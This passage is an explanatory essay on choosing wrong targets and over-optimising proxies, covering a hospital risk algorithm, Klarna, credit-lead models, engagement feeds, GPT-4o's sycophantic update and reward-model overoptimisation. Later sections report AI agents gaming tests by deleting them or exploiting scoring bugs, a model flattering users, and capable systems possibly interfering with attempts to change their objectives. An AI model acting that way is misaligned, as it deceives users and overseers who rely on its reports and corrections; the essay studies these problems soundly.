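| 1% | 1,000 | 133 |
| 20% | 1,000 | 290 |
| 40% | 1,000 | 410 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 470 |

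The first percentage point of explained variation adds 33 people, while each point between 20% and 40% adds about 6. A city whose model already explains 20% of the variation would reach more people by doubling its visits than by doubling the explained variation. It might still choose the better model if visits are expensive. But in social programmes, better predictions usually require more information about each person, and collecting it through surveys or medical tests also costs money.

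A programme can therefore disappoint even with the right target and a reasonably accurate model if it has too little to offer the people it identifies. Perdomo and colleagues similarly think that in Wisconsin it is easy to identify the pupils who need help but hard to find help that works.

### Klarna's customer-service assistant

A company can deploy a language model without choosing a target variable, but it still has to decide what counts as success. In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer-service chats. Klarna estimated that this was the work of 700 full-time agents. It said that customers now finished in under two minutes instead of 11, that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25% and that satisfaction matched that of human agents. It expected the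 assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year.

In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began hiring people again so that customers could always reach a human, but it kept its AI assistant.

Klarna had measured satisfaction as well as cost, so it is unclear why the early figures looked so good. The averages may have hidden the difficult cases. Suppose 80 of every 100 customers have a simple request, and the assistant raises their rating from 4.2 to 4.5 out of 5. If the other 20 have a complicated problem and their rating falls from 4.2 to 3.0, the average is still 4.2. Comparing the assistant with human agents could also mislead if the assistant passes its hardest cases to them, because the agents' conversations would then take longer and leave more customers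 unhappy.

Supporters of the fourth view could answer that the assistant wasn't good enough, and that a newer model would handle the complicated problems. Klarna's published averages aren't enough to tell whether this is true. The company could find out by randomly assigning customers with similar problems to the old assistant, a newer one or a person, and checking some weeks later whether each problem had been solved.

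## Whether a wrong target can be caught before deployment

Researchers found many of the wrong targets described above only after organisations had started using the models. Developers could in principle have found them earlier, but two studies suggest that data scientists' usual routine is better at filtering out targets that are hard to predict than targets that are wrong.

### From good leads to credit scores

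Passi and Barocas based their account of problem formulation on six months of fieldwork in 2017 at a large American e-commerce company, where one of them worked as a data scientist. They follow a project at a subsidiary they call CarCorp, which collects the details of people who need a car loan but have poor credit or a short credit history. CarCorp sells these details, known as leads, to car dealers. Its managers wanted better leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

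Staff first had to agree on what made a lead good. Some thought it depended on the person's salary, and others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They eventually defined a good lead as a person whom the specific dealer would finance, so the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to approve the loan. This required data on dealers' past decisions, but few dealers shared it, and the rest had little incentive to start.

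The team turned to credit scores, which strongly influence dealers' decisions. US law prevented CarCorp from getting exact scores without each person's consent. It had only approximate ranges, and only for about a tenth of its leads, and its suppliers used different ranges. Market analysis suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chance of approval, so the analysts simplified the task again and tried to predict whether someone's score was above 500.

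Their models did little better than chance. Too many people fell between 476 and 525, on either side of the cutoff. Free tax data did not help, and the team was unwilling to buy commercial data without knowing whether it would help. Two months later the company halted the project.

Each change was a reasonable response to missing data, but together they produced what Passi and Barocas call a chain of proxies. Credit scores stood in for dealers' decisions, which stood in for whether a person could get finance, which stood in for the quality of the lead. Errors build up along the chain. If each proxy had a correlation of 0.8 with what it stood in for, and the errors at each link were unrelated, credit scores would have a correlation of only about 0.51 (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) with lead quality.

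The last change also affected who might get a loan. Almost anyone could suit some dealer under the matching task, but under the 500 rule CarCorp might never have referred people with lower scores to dealers, even though some dealers may have financed such people before. Passi and Barocas point out that the rule could also have done some good by introducing dealers to customers unlike those they usually favoured. The team did not debate either effect.

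The project ended because the models predicted credit scores poorly. If they had predicted well, the team would still have needed to check whether dealers were getting better leads, and Passi and Barocas describe no such check. By the end, even the business analyst blamed the failure on the difficulty of telling low credit scores apart, without returning to the original goal.

### Targets that survive because they are easy to predict

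The researchers behind *Measurement as Bricolage* interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, about how they had chosen targets in past projects. "Bricolage" means making do with the materials at hand, which here were data that someone had usually collected for another purpose. The interviewees weighed five criteria:

- validity, or whether the target captures the construct;
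- predictability, or how well a model can predict it;
- simplicity, or how easily the team can explain and maintain it;
- portability, or whether the definition will work in another hospital or school district;
- resources, or what it costs to collect the data and run the system.

They applied some of these criteria more strictly than others. Several had fixed cutoffs for predictive performance, and one used an AUC of 0.7 to decide whether to go ahead with a project. They were more willing to compromise on validity, especially when the stakes seemed low. The researchers suggest this is because performance is a single number, while arguing for validity requires several kinds of evidence.

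When a target proved hard to predict, a data scientist could swap it for another. One interviewee wanted to predict complications of diabetes and began with heart disease, which the model predicted badly. The interviewee then switched to kidney function. Some of the model's inputs were closely related to how the new outcome was defined, so it was unclear whether the model had learned anything useful. The project was only meant to demonstrate a method, and the interviewee would have worried more about this if the model were being used in a clinic.

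Swapping one target for another can go wrong. Suppose a school wants to find struggling pupils and can train a model to predict either teachers' assessments or absences next term. If the model's predictions are related to struggling only through the label, their correlation with struggling is their correlation with the label multiplied by the label's correlation with struggling.

| Label | Label's correlation with struggling | Predictions' correlation with the label | Predictions' correlation with struggling |
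|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's assessment | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Absence next term | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 |

The model that predicts absences scores much better in tests but is worse at finding struggling pupils. The school can calculate only the third column from the training records, so a team that tries different targets until it finds one it can predict well will choose absences.

Swapping is sometimes right, because a valid target is of little use if nobody can predict it. If the predictions correlated at only 0.3 with teachers' assessments, the figure in the last column would fall to 0.27, and the school would do better predicting absences. But the school can't tell which situation it is in without a separate measure of struggling.

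Colleagues can also push a team towards a weaker target. One interviewee built a model of student engagement that combined several outcomes, but software engineers and product managers distrusted it when it contradicted their beliefs about new features. The interviewee instead used a single outcome that these colleagues regarded as "hard data", which was easier to defend.

At least one interviewee caught a fault that accuracy had hidden. A model to flag patients at risk of coeliac disease predicted test results well, but the interviewee then realised that doctors had tested only patients who already seemed ill, while the clinic wanted to use the model on everyone. The labels were selective, and the team abandoned the project when it could not find a way round this. The interviewee found the problem by asking how patients came to have a label, which takes no special software. The researchers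 recruited the fifteen interviewees through their own professional networks, so the interviews can't show how often data scientists ask this question.

### Choosing a target with instant feedback

Trying a new target used to mean preparing the data again and training another model, which could take weeks. Software can now do much of this work. In *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables* (Guo, Gotz and Wang, 2025), 20 people chose targets in two ways. In one, the person proposed a target and the software reported how well a model could predict it. In the other, the software proposed targets that a model could predict well, and the person judged whether they suited the purpose. The second way was faster, but it drew people towards targets that suited the purpose less well.

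Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026) followed this with a larger experiment, published under the same title, on 48 students with some training in machine learning. The students used survey data about the effects of COVID-19 on university life to find one target for whether the pandemic had harmed a student's academic performance and another for whether it had harmed a student's mental health. For each task, they could choose one of ten yes-or-no survey outcomes or join two with "or", which gave 10 single targets and 45 pairs.

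When a student picked a target, the software trained a model and reported its sensitivity, the share of positive cases the model found. One version made no recommendations. The other three ranked all 55 targets, one by relevance, one by sensitivity and one by a combination of the two. The researchers measured relevance by using a language model to compare each target's wording with the goal's. Each student used a different version for each of the two tasks, so 24 students used each version.

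Students who saw no recommendations, or saw targets ranked by sensitivity, chose targets that models could predict better but that were less relevant, by more than one standard deviation. Without recommendations, students typically started with relevant targets and moved to less relevant ones as they tried to increase sensitivity. They did not seem to notice, since students using each of the four versions rated their final choices as moderately relevant on average.

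Guo and colleagues call this performance bias, and found that displaying a relevance score reduced it. This finding is partly circular, because they judged the final choices by the same score that some students had seen. However, the result held when they replaced that score with one based on the students' own comparisons of targets. Students also took less time on average with the version that combined both criteria (286 seconds, compared with 402 with no recommendations), but the difference was not statistically significant.

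All four versions of the experiment gave quick feedback, so it can't show whether slower feedback would have led to better choices. The researchers had also picked survey outcomes that forced a trade-off between relevance and sensitivity, and experts might be less swayed by a high score than students. The experiment does show that people can drift away from the purpose even when they choose every target themselves and nobody is pressing them for accuracy.

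### Four steps before launch

Existing guidance on catching a wrong target can be combined into a short procedure:

1. Write down the construct and the decision that the prediction will guide.
2. List several labels that could stand in for the construct.
3. Train a model on each label and compare whom the models select.
4. Test the scores against outcomes they should predict and outcomes they should not.

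The first step in catching a wrong target is to state what the model predicts, which organisations often can't do. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) draws on work with dozens of healthcare organisations, insurers, technology companies and regulators. It describes an analyst who asks a health team which variable its "risk engine" predicts. The team lead is confused by the question and answers that it predicts risk. The analyst finds the actual target, next year's medical costs, only in the developer's promotional material. The analyst then asks what decision the score supports, learns that it selects patients for extra help, and concludes that the ideal target is future health need.

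The playbook recommends that organisations list all their algorithms, put a senior person in charge of the list, and compare each model's actual target with its ideal one. If the two differ, the organisation should retrain the model on a better label, collect new data or stop using it. Obermeyer and colleagues warn that no automated check can reveal a wrong target, because somebody first has to say what the right one would be. In their experience, wrong targets are far more common than models that have the right target but predict it poorly for some groups. However, they specialise in label choice and are judging from organisations they worked with, so their experience can't show how common wrong targets are in general.

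The people who will use a model can often help catch a wrong target. Developers of the screening tool for Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline trained it to predict whether a child would enter foster care or be reported again. Guo and colleagues recount that the hotline's workers later objected that those outcomes reflected severe, long-term maltreatment, while their priority was to identify immediate danger. The developers could have heard this objection before they finished the model.

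For the second and third steps, a small change in a label can matter as much as a change of subject. In the hospital study, models trained on cost and on illness selected noticeably different patients. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) cites similar findings from tax audits, where predicting whether someone has underpaid selects different people from predicting how much. Suppose one taxpayer has a 90% chance of owing an extra $1,000 and another has a 10% chance of owing an extra $50,000. A model that predicts whether someone has underpaid ranks the first taxpayer higher, but one that predicts the amount ranks the second higher, because the expected sums are $900 and $5,000. The right target depends on whether the tax office wants to catch more people or recover more money. *Fairness-Aware Interactive Target Variable Definition* (2025)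 presents a tool for simulating the effects of different target definitions, with hiring as its example.

The validity framework of Coston, Kawakami and colleagues covers problems beyond the label. Guo and colleagues summarise it as covering three kinds of mismatch: the target may be a poor proxy for the construct, the people in the training data may differ from those the model will score, as in the coeliac project, or the inputs may have no plausible causal connection with the target.

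The fourth step is to check that a score predicts other signs of the same construct. One of the fifteen data scientists measured students' work ethic by comparing their school grades with the grades their test scores would suggest. Students who scored badly on this measure were more willing than others to copy homework, which gave the data scientist some reason to trust it. The fourth step also includes checking that the score does not mainly measure something else.

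### A test for predicting the wrong thing

This second requirement is called discriminant validity. A questionnaire for depression lacks it if the answers reveal anxiety just as well. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) presents a statistical test of it for models that predict yes-or-no outcomes. An analyst names one or more permissible proxies, which are reasonable measures of the construct, and an impermissible proxy, which the model should not be predicting. For a law school that wants to admit students who will do well, permissible proxies could include grades and passing the bar exam, and an impermissible one could be race.

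The test then asks which outcomes the score predicts best. A score trained on grades is not a probability of being White or passing an exam, so the analyst first calibrates it separately for each outcome on held-out data. This converts the score into the best available probability for that outcome. The analyst then calculates the loss, or penalty for error, for each person and outcome. If L(Ỹ) is the loss for the impermissible proxy and L(Yⱼ) is the loss for permissible proxy j, the two hypotheses are

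H₀: E[L(Ỹ)] ≤ E[L(Yⱼ)] for at least one j

H₁: E[L(Ỹ)] > E[L(Yⱼ)] for every j

The null hypothesis H₀ is that the score predicts the impermissible proxy at least as well as it predicts one of the permissible ones. The score passes only if there is strong evidence against H₀. A failure is inconclusive, because the model may be at fault or the sample may be too small. When there are several permissible proxies, the analyst ranks each person's losses from smallest to largest and checks whether the impermissible proxy ranks worse on average than chance would explain.

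Coston tried this on records of American law students. The model used admission-test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. The permissible proxies were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed easily for gender, which was the worst-predicted of the four outcomes for 45.7% of students and the best-predicted for only 2.4%. It failed for race, which the data recorded as White or non-White and which was the best-predicted outcome for 91% of students.

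A second model, trained to hide race, also failed. Both models would have passed before calibration, and Coston takes this as evidence that calibration reveals information about race that is hidden in the raw scores.

Calibration does not remove the effect of how common each outcome is, however, and this weakens the result. In these data, 93% of students were White. Suppose the score were a random number. After calibration, it would give every student a 93% chance of being White, with an average log loss of

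−(0.93 × ln 0.93 + 0.07 × ln 0.07) ≈ 0.25

The random score would give every student a 50% chance of above-median grades, with a loss of −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. It would therefore seem to predict race much better than it predicts grades, although it contains no information about either. Almost any realistic model would fail the test for race on these data for the same reason.

Other evidence still supports the concern about the first model. Its AUC, a measure that doesn't depend on how common an outcome is, was 0.89 for race, 0.76 for the bar exam and 0.63 for the first-year grades it was trained to predict. The case against the second model is weaker. Its training cut the correlation between its predictions and race from 0.39 to 0.10, yet the test result hardly changed. A better version of the test might measure how much a score improves on guessing the average for each outcome.

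Coston also tested whether the COMPAS score measures anything beyond youth, using re-arrest within two years as the permissible proxy and being under 25 as an impermissible one. The test did not show that it does, and the AUCs were almost equal, at 0.70 for re-arrest and 0.69 for being under 25. This result probably has the same weakness, since fewer defendants were under 25 than were re-arrested. A second test, with race as the impermissible proxy, was also inconclusive, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a cutoff of 0.025.

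Even a clear pass would not have shown that COMPAS measures crime. Coston stresses that a model can predict re-arrest better than age or race while re-arrest remains a poor measure of reoffending. The analyst also has to suspect in advance which proxies are flawed. A hospital that believed cost was a good measure of need would have listed it as a permissible proxy, and a model that predicted cost well would have been more likely to pass.

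### The need for a second measure

All of these checks compare the target with other evidence about the construct. If a hospital's only records of illness are bills, it can write down that it cares about need, but it can't test whether bills measure need. Even with two measures, someone needs a reason to trust one more than the other.

The second measure doesn't have to cover everyone. One of the fifteen data scientists worked on an online mathematics platform and wanted to know whether changes to its content helped weak readers, but only a small fraction of schools supplied reading-test scores. The team trained a model to predict those scores from how students behaved in an early lesson, checked it where scores were available, and used it for everyone else. CarCorp could have run a similar check because a few dealers shared their loan decisions. Before building a model to predict credit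 scores above 500, the team could have checked how well such scores matched those decisions. The result would have been reliable for other dealers only if they made decisions in much the same way.

Knowing about the problem is not always enough to avoid it. Black and colleagues describe a class of 37 graduate students who had all taken a machine learning course. After a 45-minute lecture on how choices at each stage of a project can cause harm, the students had half an hour to analyse a system in groups. Many could not state clearly what it should predict. In the group working on organ transplants, some students wrote that the model should decide who ought to receive an organ, while others wrote that it should predict who would receive one. Professionals with more time might do better, but the exercise suggests that people can learn the terms from a lecture or a checklist and still choose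 the wrong target.

There is little evidence on whether checklists change what organisations deploy. Black and colleagues reviewed about 1,000 papers on fairness in machine learning, published mostly between 2018 and 2022, and found about 300 that addressed a particular stage of a project. Few of those dealt with problem formulation. The researchers knew of no study that had evaluated existing guidelines for scoping projects in practice, or the questions that Wang and colleagues want developers to answer. Preliminary studies had examined datasheets, a well-known form for documenting how a dataset was made, but no study had tested them with people building a real model.

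Slow checks may also come too late. In 2020 Upstart agreed to let a civil rights law firm investigate its lending model for racial discrimination. The investigators looked for a less discriminatory alternative by testing different combinations of inputs, without changing the target. They found one, but by then Upstart had updated its model.

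## Whether optimising harder makes a wrong objective worse

The hospital algorithm ranked patients by predicted cost but did nothing to raise that cost. Other systems work by pushing a score up. A social media feed picks the posts likely to draw the most clicks and replies, and developers adjust chatbots until their answers earn higher ratings. Some AI safety researchers think a wrong target does more damage in systems like these, and that the damage grows as the systems become more capable. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the worry that AI will do more harm if people get better at optimising objectives without getting better at specifying them.

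Optimising a proxy usually brings less benefit than you would expect from the rising score. The more alarming claim is that, beyond some point, it leaves people worse off than if nobody had optimised.

### Why high scores disappoint

When someone optimises a proxy, its link to the construct tends to weaken. Researchers call this the Goodhart effect, after the economist Charles Goodhart. In the simplest case, the cause is luck. Suppose a chatbot can give many answers to a question, and a rater gives each one a score U = V + E, where V is the answer's true value and E is the rater's error. If V and E are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero, the average true value of answers that score u is

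E[V | U = u] = u × var(V) / (var(V) + var(E))

The E before the bracket still means an average. If V and E have equal variances, answers that score 4 have an average true value of 2, because on average half of a high score is luck.

Suppose both variances are 1. The top-scoring answer out of 10 has an average score of 2.2 and an average true value of 1.1. For the top-scoring answer out of 1,000, the figures are 4.6 and 2.3. Searching harder roughly doubles both the true value and the gap between it and the score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive the same formula and point out that if this effect were the only problem, the true value would always rise with the score.

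Very large errors can remove even that gain. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed errors, which are occasionally enormous. A scoring bug that sometimes gives a worthless answer a huge score would produce such errors. The paper proves that if the errors are independent of true value and have much heavier tails, then as the score threshold rises, the answers above it end up no better on average than answers picked at random.

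The table shows how this happens when V has variance 1 and E has variance 3. The last column uses a standard heavy-tailed distribution, Student's t with three degrees of freedom.

| Score | Average true value, normal errors | Average true value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 0.2 |

When errors are heavy-tailed, roughly one answer in 1,000 scores above 10, so a search through enough answers will find some. Almost every one of them scores that high because the rater made one big mistake.

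Kwa and colleagues checked whether this happens with reward models, which developers train on human judgments and use to score another model's answers during training. The scores from the two open-source reward models they examined seemed light-tailed, which suggests the errors are too. If errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, further optimisation keeps adding value. But Kwa and colleagues think independence probably fails in practice, and that future scores could have heavier tails.

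### Objectives that leave something out

A score can also mislead without any random error, by omitting something people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content feed whose designers care about four things: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The objective includes only the first two because diversity is costly to measure and well-being extremely hard. The feed's true value is the sum of all four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four values can't add up to more than 100.

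The table starts from an invented feed with plenty of diversity and well-being, and follows an optimiser that raises the two measured attributes equally.

| Each measured attribute | Each omitted attribute | Sum of measured attributes | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimisation helps at first, because the feed had given little weight to revenue and engagement. By the last step, raising the measured sum by 0.14 lowers true value by about 1.9.

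In this example the loss stops there, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that under certain assumptions the loss has no limit, whichever attributes the designers include in the objective. They assume that people want more of every attribute and that the attributes compete for the same resources. They also assume that pushing the world far enough in any direction eventually becomes impossible or undesirable, as happens when each attribute brings diminishing returns. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to do serious damage, and the optimiser must run to the end without anyone changing its objective.

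Designers have some control over that last condition. In the same model, they can guarantee improvement by updating the objective to cover whatever currently matters most, if the optimiser wastes no resources and doesn't change the world faster than they can respond. In the table, they would have to notice at the second row that diversity was falling. They could also require the optimiser to leave the omitted attributes unchanged, but this is hard when nobody has a full list of them.

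### Feeds that rank by engagement

Real platforms also need a narrower target than the one they care about. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* explains that the goal of keeping users entertained is too broad to determine which post to show each user at a given moment. Platforms therefore predict engagement. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by the predicted chance of ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering for at least two minutes.

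Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared this ranking with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Users saw the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted more like each one.

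Users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 lower than those in the recent set. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24). Twitter's own trials had found that ranking by engagement made people spend more time on the site, so the ranking was raising the company's measure while showing users political tweets they said they wanted less.

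Asking users what they want is an imperfect alternative. Milli and colleagues took the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated and picked the ten that the person most wanted. The new list was less angry and hostile, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the user's own opponents stayed about the same. A real feed based on stated preferences might turn out differently, because a platform has millions of posts to choose from instead of twenty.

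*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) suggests how the mismatch could grow. It surveyed 715 American users about their values and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. The accounts people followed tended to share their values, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the values X's algorithm promoted had a correlation of −0.15 with users' own.

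The researchers suspect that replies explain this. People mostly like and repost what they agree with, but they also reply to posts that annoy them, and X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Suppose a user has a 40% chance of liking one post and a 0.5% chance of replying to it, and a 10% chance of liking another and a 2% chance of replying to it. If likes count 1 and replies 27, the first post scores 0.54 and the second 0.64, so the feed ranks the second higher even though the user is less likely to like it. If the user then argues with it, the algorithm learns to show more posts of that kind, much as police patrols lead to arrests that bring more patrols.

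This explanation remains a hypothesis because Epstein and colleagues did not test it causally. Only about 65 of the 961 engagements they analysed (6.8%) were replies. In a replication, the promoted values again conflicted with Democrats' values but slightly matched Republicans'. Milli and colleagues compared two rankings at one point in time. Both studies are good evidence that engagement is a flawed target, but neither shows what would happen if a platform became better at maximising it.

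### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to release an update that made GPT-4o, a model offered in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. The company uses reinforcement learning, scoring a model's responses and adjusting the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether a response is correct, safe and helpful, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

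Users sometimes prefer a response that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and several other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Changing only the weight given to user ratings could be enough to make training favour flattery, as an invented example shows. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users give them 5 and 9. If user ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, at 7.4 to 6.6. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 7.2 to 6.8.

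OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of those required for launch measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but that trial relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it could miss much the same problems as the new training signal. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users had responded well.

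By the Sunday after the release, something was clearly wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day. The company said in its first public statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to hands-on testers, and block launches over behavioural problems even when the metrics look good.

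This is the clearest public case of a widely used model getting worse because its developer rewarded the wrong thing. However, OpenAI changed several parts of the training at once and called its diagnosis an early assessment. It also changed what it was optimising, so the episode is weak evidence about the effect of optimising harder.

### Over-optimised reward models

Laboratory experiments can keep the objective fixed and vary only how strongly a model is optimised for it. In the best-known of these, from 2022, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of human raters, because collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments, optimised a language model against the smaller models, and checked the results with the gold model.

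They measured optimisation by a distance d, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the language model's behaviour has moved from where it started. One of their methods was simply to generate n answers and keep the one the small reward model scored highest. For this method, the gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gold score rises to 2.5 at d = 5 and is back to zero at d = 10. Reinforcement learning gave a slightly different curve, which also rose and then fell.

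Luck alone cannot explain the fall, because under the earlier formula the true value never declines. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may give ever higher scores as answers get longer, and optimisation then produces answers far longer than anyone wants. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that a curve of the same form fits training methods that use no separate reward model, so the problem is not limited to reward models.

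These curves support the claim that too much optimisation can undo its own gains, but give less support to the idea that more capable models make the problem worse. When Gao and colleagues replaced a language model of 1.2 billion parameters with one of 6 billion, the gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between the two reward models' scores was nearly the same. They tested only two sizes, and they warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a score on purpose.

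How much optimisation is too much depends partly on how much the score's designers know. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a much larger gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of pairs of answers. They found that the greatest achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, pushing further brings no more benefit and risks over-optimisation. Extra data helps, but slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by only about 41%.

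Both experiments use a gold model in place of human raters, so they can measure only how far a reward model departs from its raters' judgments, not how far those judgments depart from what is good for people. That second gap was the problem with the thumbs-up signal in ChatGPT.

### Passing the test without doing the task

For programming tasks, developers can replace ratings with tests that a program either passes or fails. In the usual method, which *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes, developers give an AI agent a real bug report and a copy of the software from before the bug was fixed, then reward the agent if hidden tests pass. Agents can earn the reward without fixing the bug by deleting tests, writing code that works only for the test inputs, or stopping early with a signal that reports success. The paper investigates agents that recover the original programmers' fix from the files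 around them instead of solving the problem.

Leading models also game their scoring outside training. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models from several developers got impossibly high scores on its tasks by exploiting bugs in the scoring code. When asked, the models disavowed cheating and showed that they knew users would not want it, so they had not simply misunderstood the task.

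*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) comes closer to testing whether heavier optimisation is responsible. It gave the same tasks to DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a variant trained with reinforcement learning. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such studies, V3 exploited the scoring in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%. The survey calls this suggestive evidence from one family of models. It is still the most direct sign that training a model harder on a score can teach it to exploit scores, and a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

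Benchmarks that give no credit for admitting ignorance cause a milder version of the problem. Most give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so the best strategy is never to abstain, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this scoring is one reason language models state falsehoods with confidence.

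Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others right. It will average 70 points if it guesses and score 60 if it answers "I don't know" instead, so a developer who picks the higher-scoring version will pick the one that gives about 30 false answers. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, the guessing version would average 40 and the other would still score 60. Kalai and colleagues want the field to change how the benchmarks that dominate public rankings are scored, because adding a few new tests for false statements would leave the old incentive in place.

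### How far the hospital algorithm is a guide

As in these systems, the hospital algorithm's proxy agreed with its purpose in most cases, which made it seem safe, and tests that relied on the proxy did not reveal the fault. The hospital was also optimising in a weak sense when it automatically put forward the top 3% of patients by predicted cost. This favoured patients whose bills overstated their need, just as picking the top-scoring answer favours answers that scored well by luck.

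The main difference is in what happens to the score once the system is running.

| System | What pushes the score up | Repair made or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital algorithm | Nothing; it ranks patients by predicted cost | A new label |
| Engagement feed | The platform selects posts, and users' reactions shape later selections | More weight on stated preferences |
| GPT-4o update | Training changes the model's responses | A return to the earlier version |
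| Coding agents | Training, and the agent's own actions during the task | Tests and environments that are harder to exploit |
| Language models on benchmarks | Training, and developers' choice of which version to keep | Penalties for wrong answers |

The cost model could not increase patients' bills or develop new kinds of error. Its errors followed one stable pattern, unequal access to care, so a single change of label removed most of them. A coding agent can try many strategies, and a developer who closes one loophole can't be sure the agent won't find another. An engagement feed also influences what people write, so the posts it learns from next year will partly reflect what it promoted this year.

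The repairs in the table suggest that current systems are still closer to the hospital case than the strongest warnings imply. People noticed the faults and either fixed the objective or have a plausible way to fix it. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) concede that most known examples of reward hacking are benign and that changing the objective typically solves them, but they think this will stop being true for far more capable systems.

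Their argument concerns objectives that score only outcomes, not how the system achieves them. They imagine a humanoid robot, which falls over harmlessly if an untrained network controls it. A superintelligent robot maximising an arbitrary score computed from its camera images may instead make the world unlivable, because it is competent enough to do so. They prove that, under certain conditions, an objective has to contain an impractically large amount of information about what people want before a sufficiently capable system can safely maximise it. A comparison between two answers provides at most one bit. They also prove that limiting a system's capability by the right amount gives valuable results, which fits the rise and fall in the reward-model experiments.

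The proof assumes that the system has an accurate model of its environment, that it fully maximises its score and that its objective stays fixed. Developers today don't keep the objective fixed. OpenAI replaced its faulty model within days, and the hospital algorithm's manufacturer worked with its critics to retrain the product. The proof also doesn't cover training that scores actions directly, for instance by rewarding a system for imitating people.

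The hospital case therefore remains a useful guide only if people can still correct an objective after they see its effects. They could lose that ability if a system did irreversible damage before anyone noticed, or if it interfered with attempts to change its objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say their own remedy has to rule out the second possibility. A model that predicts medical bills can't do either, so the fact that it was easy to fix is no evidence that a more capable system would be.

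## Whether more capable models can work out the right objective

The hospital algorithm's developers could give it a column of bills to predict, but they had no way to specify what the programme was for. Developers can describe a programme's purpose to a language model in ordinary words. An insurer could describe its nursing programme, list the columns in its records and prompt a model to suggest what to predict. A capable model's response might include a warning that bills are a poor measure of need, or a question about what the insurer means by "need". If models can do this reliably, wrong targets may turn out to be mainly a fault of older systems.

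### Knowing an aim and pursuing it

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett made this case more generally in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), an essay on the forum LessWrong. Writers on AI safety had long thought it would be extremely hard to write down a function that scores outcomes the way people would. Barnett argued that GPT-4 came close to being such a function, because it could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people. Developers could then consult a model's judgment instead of trying to list everything that matters. Barnett concluded that specifying human values was easier than those writers had expected, but did not claim that this alone would make AI safe.

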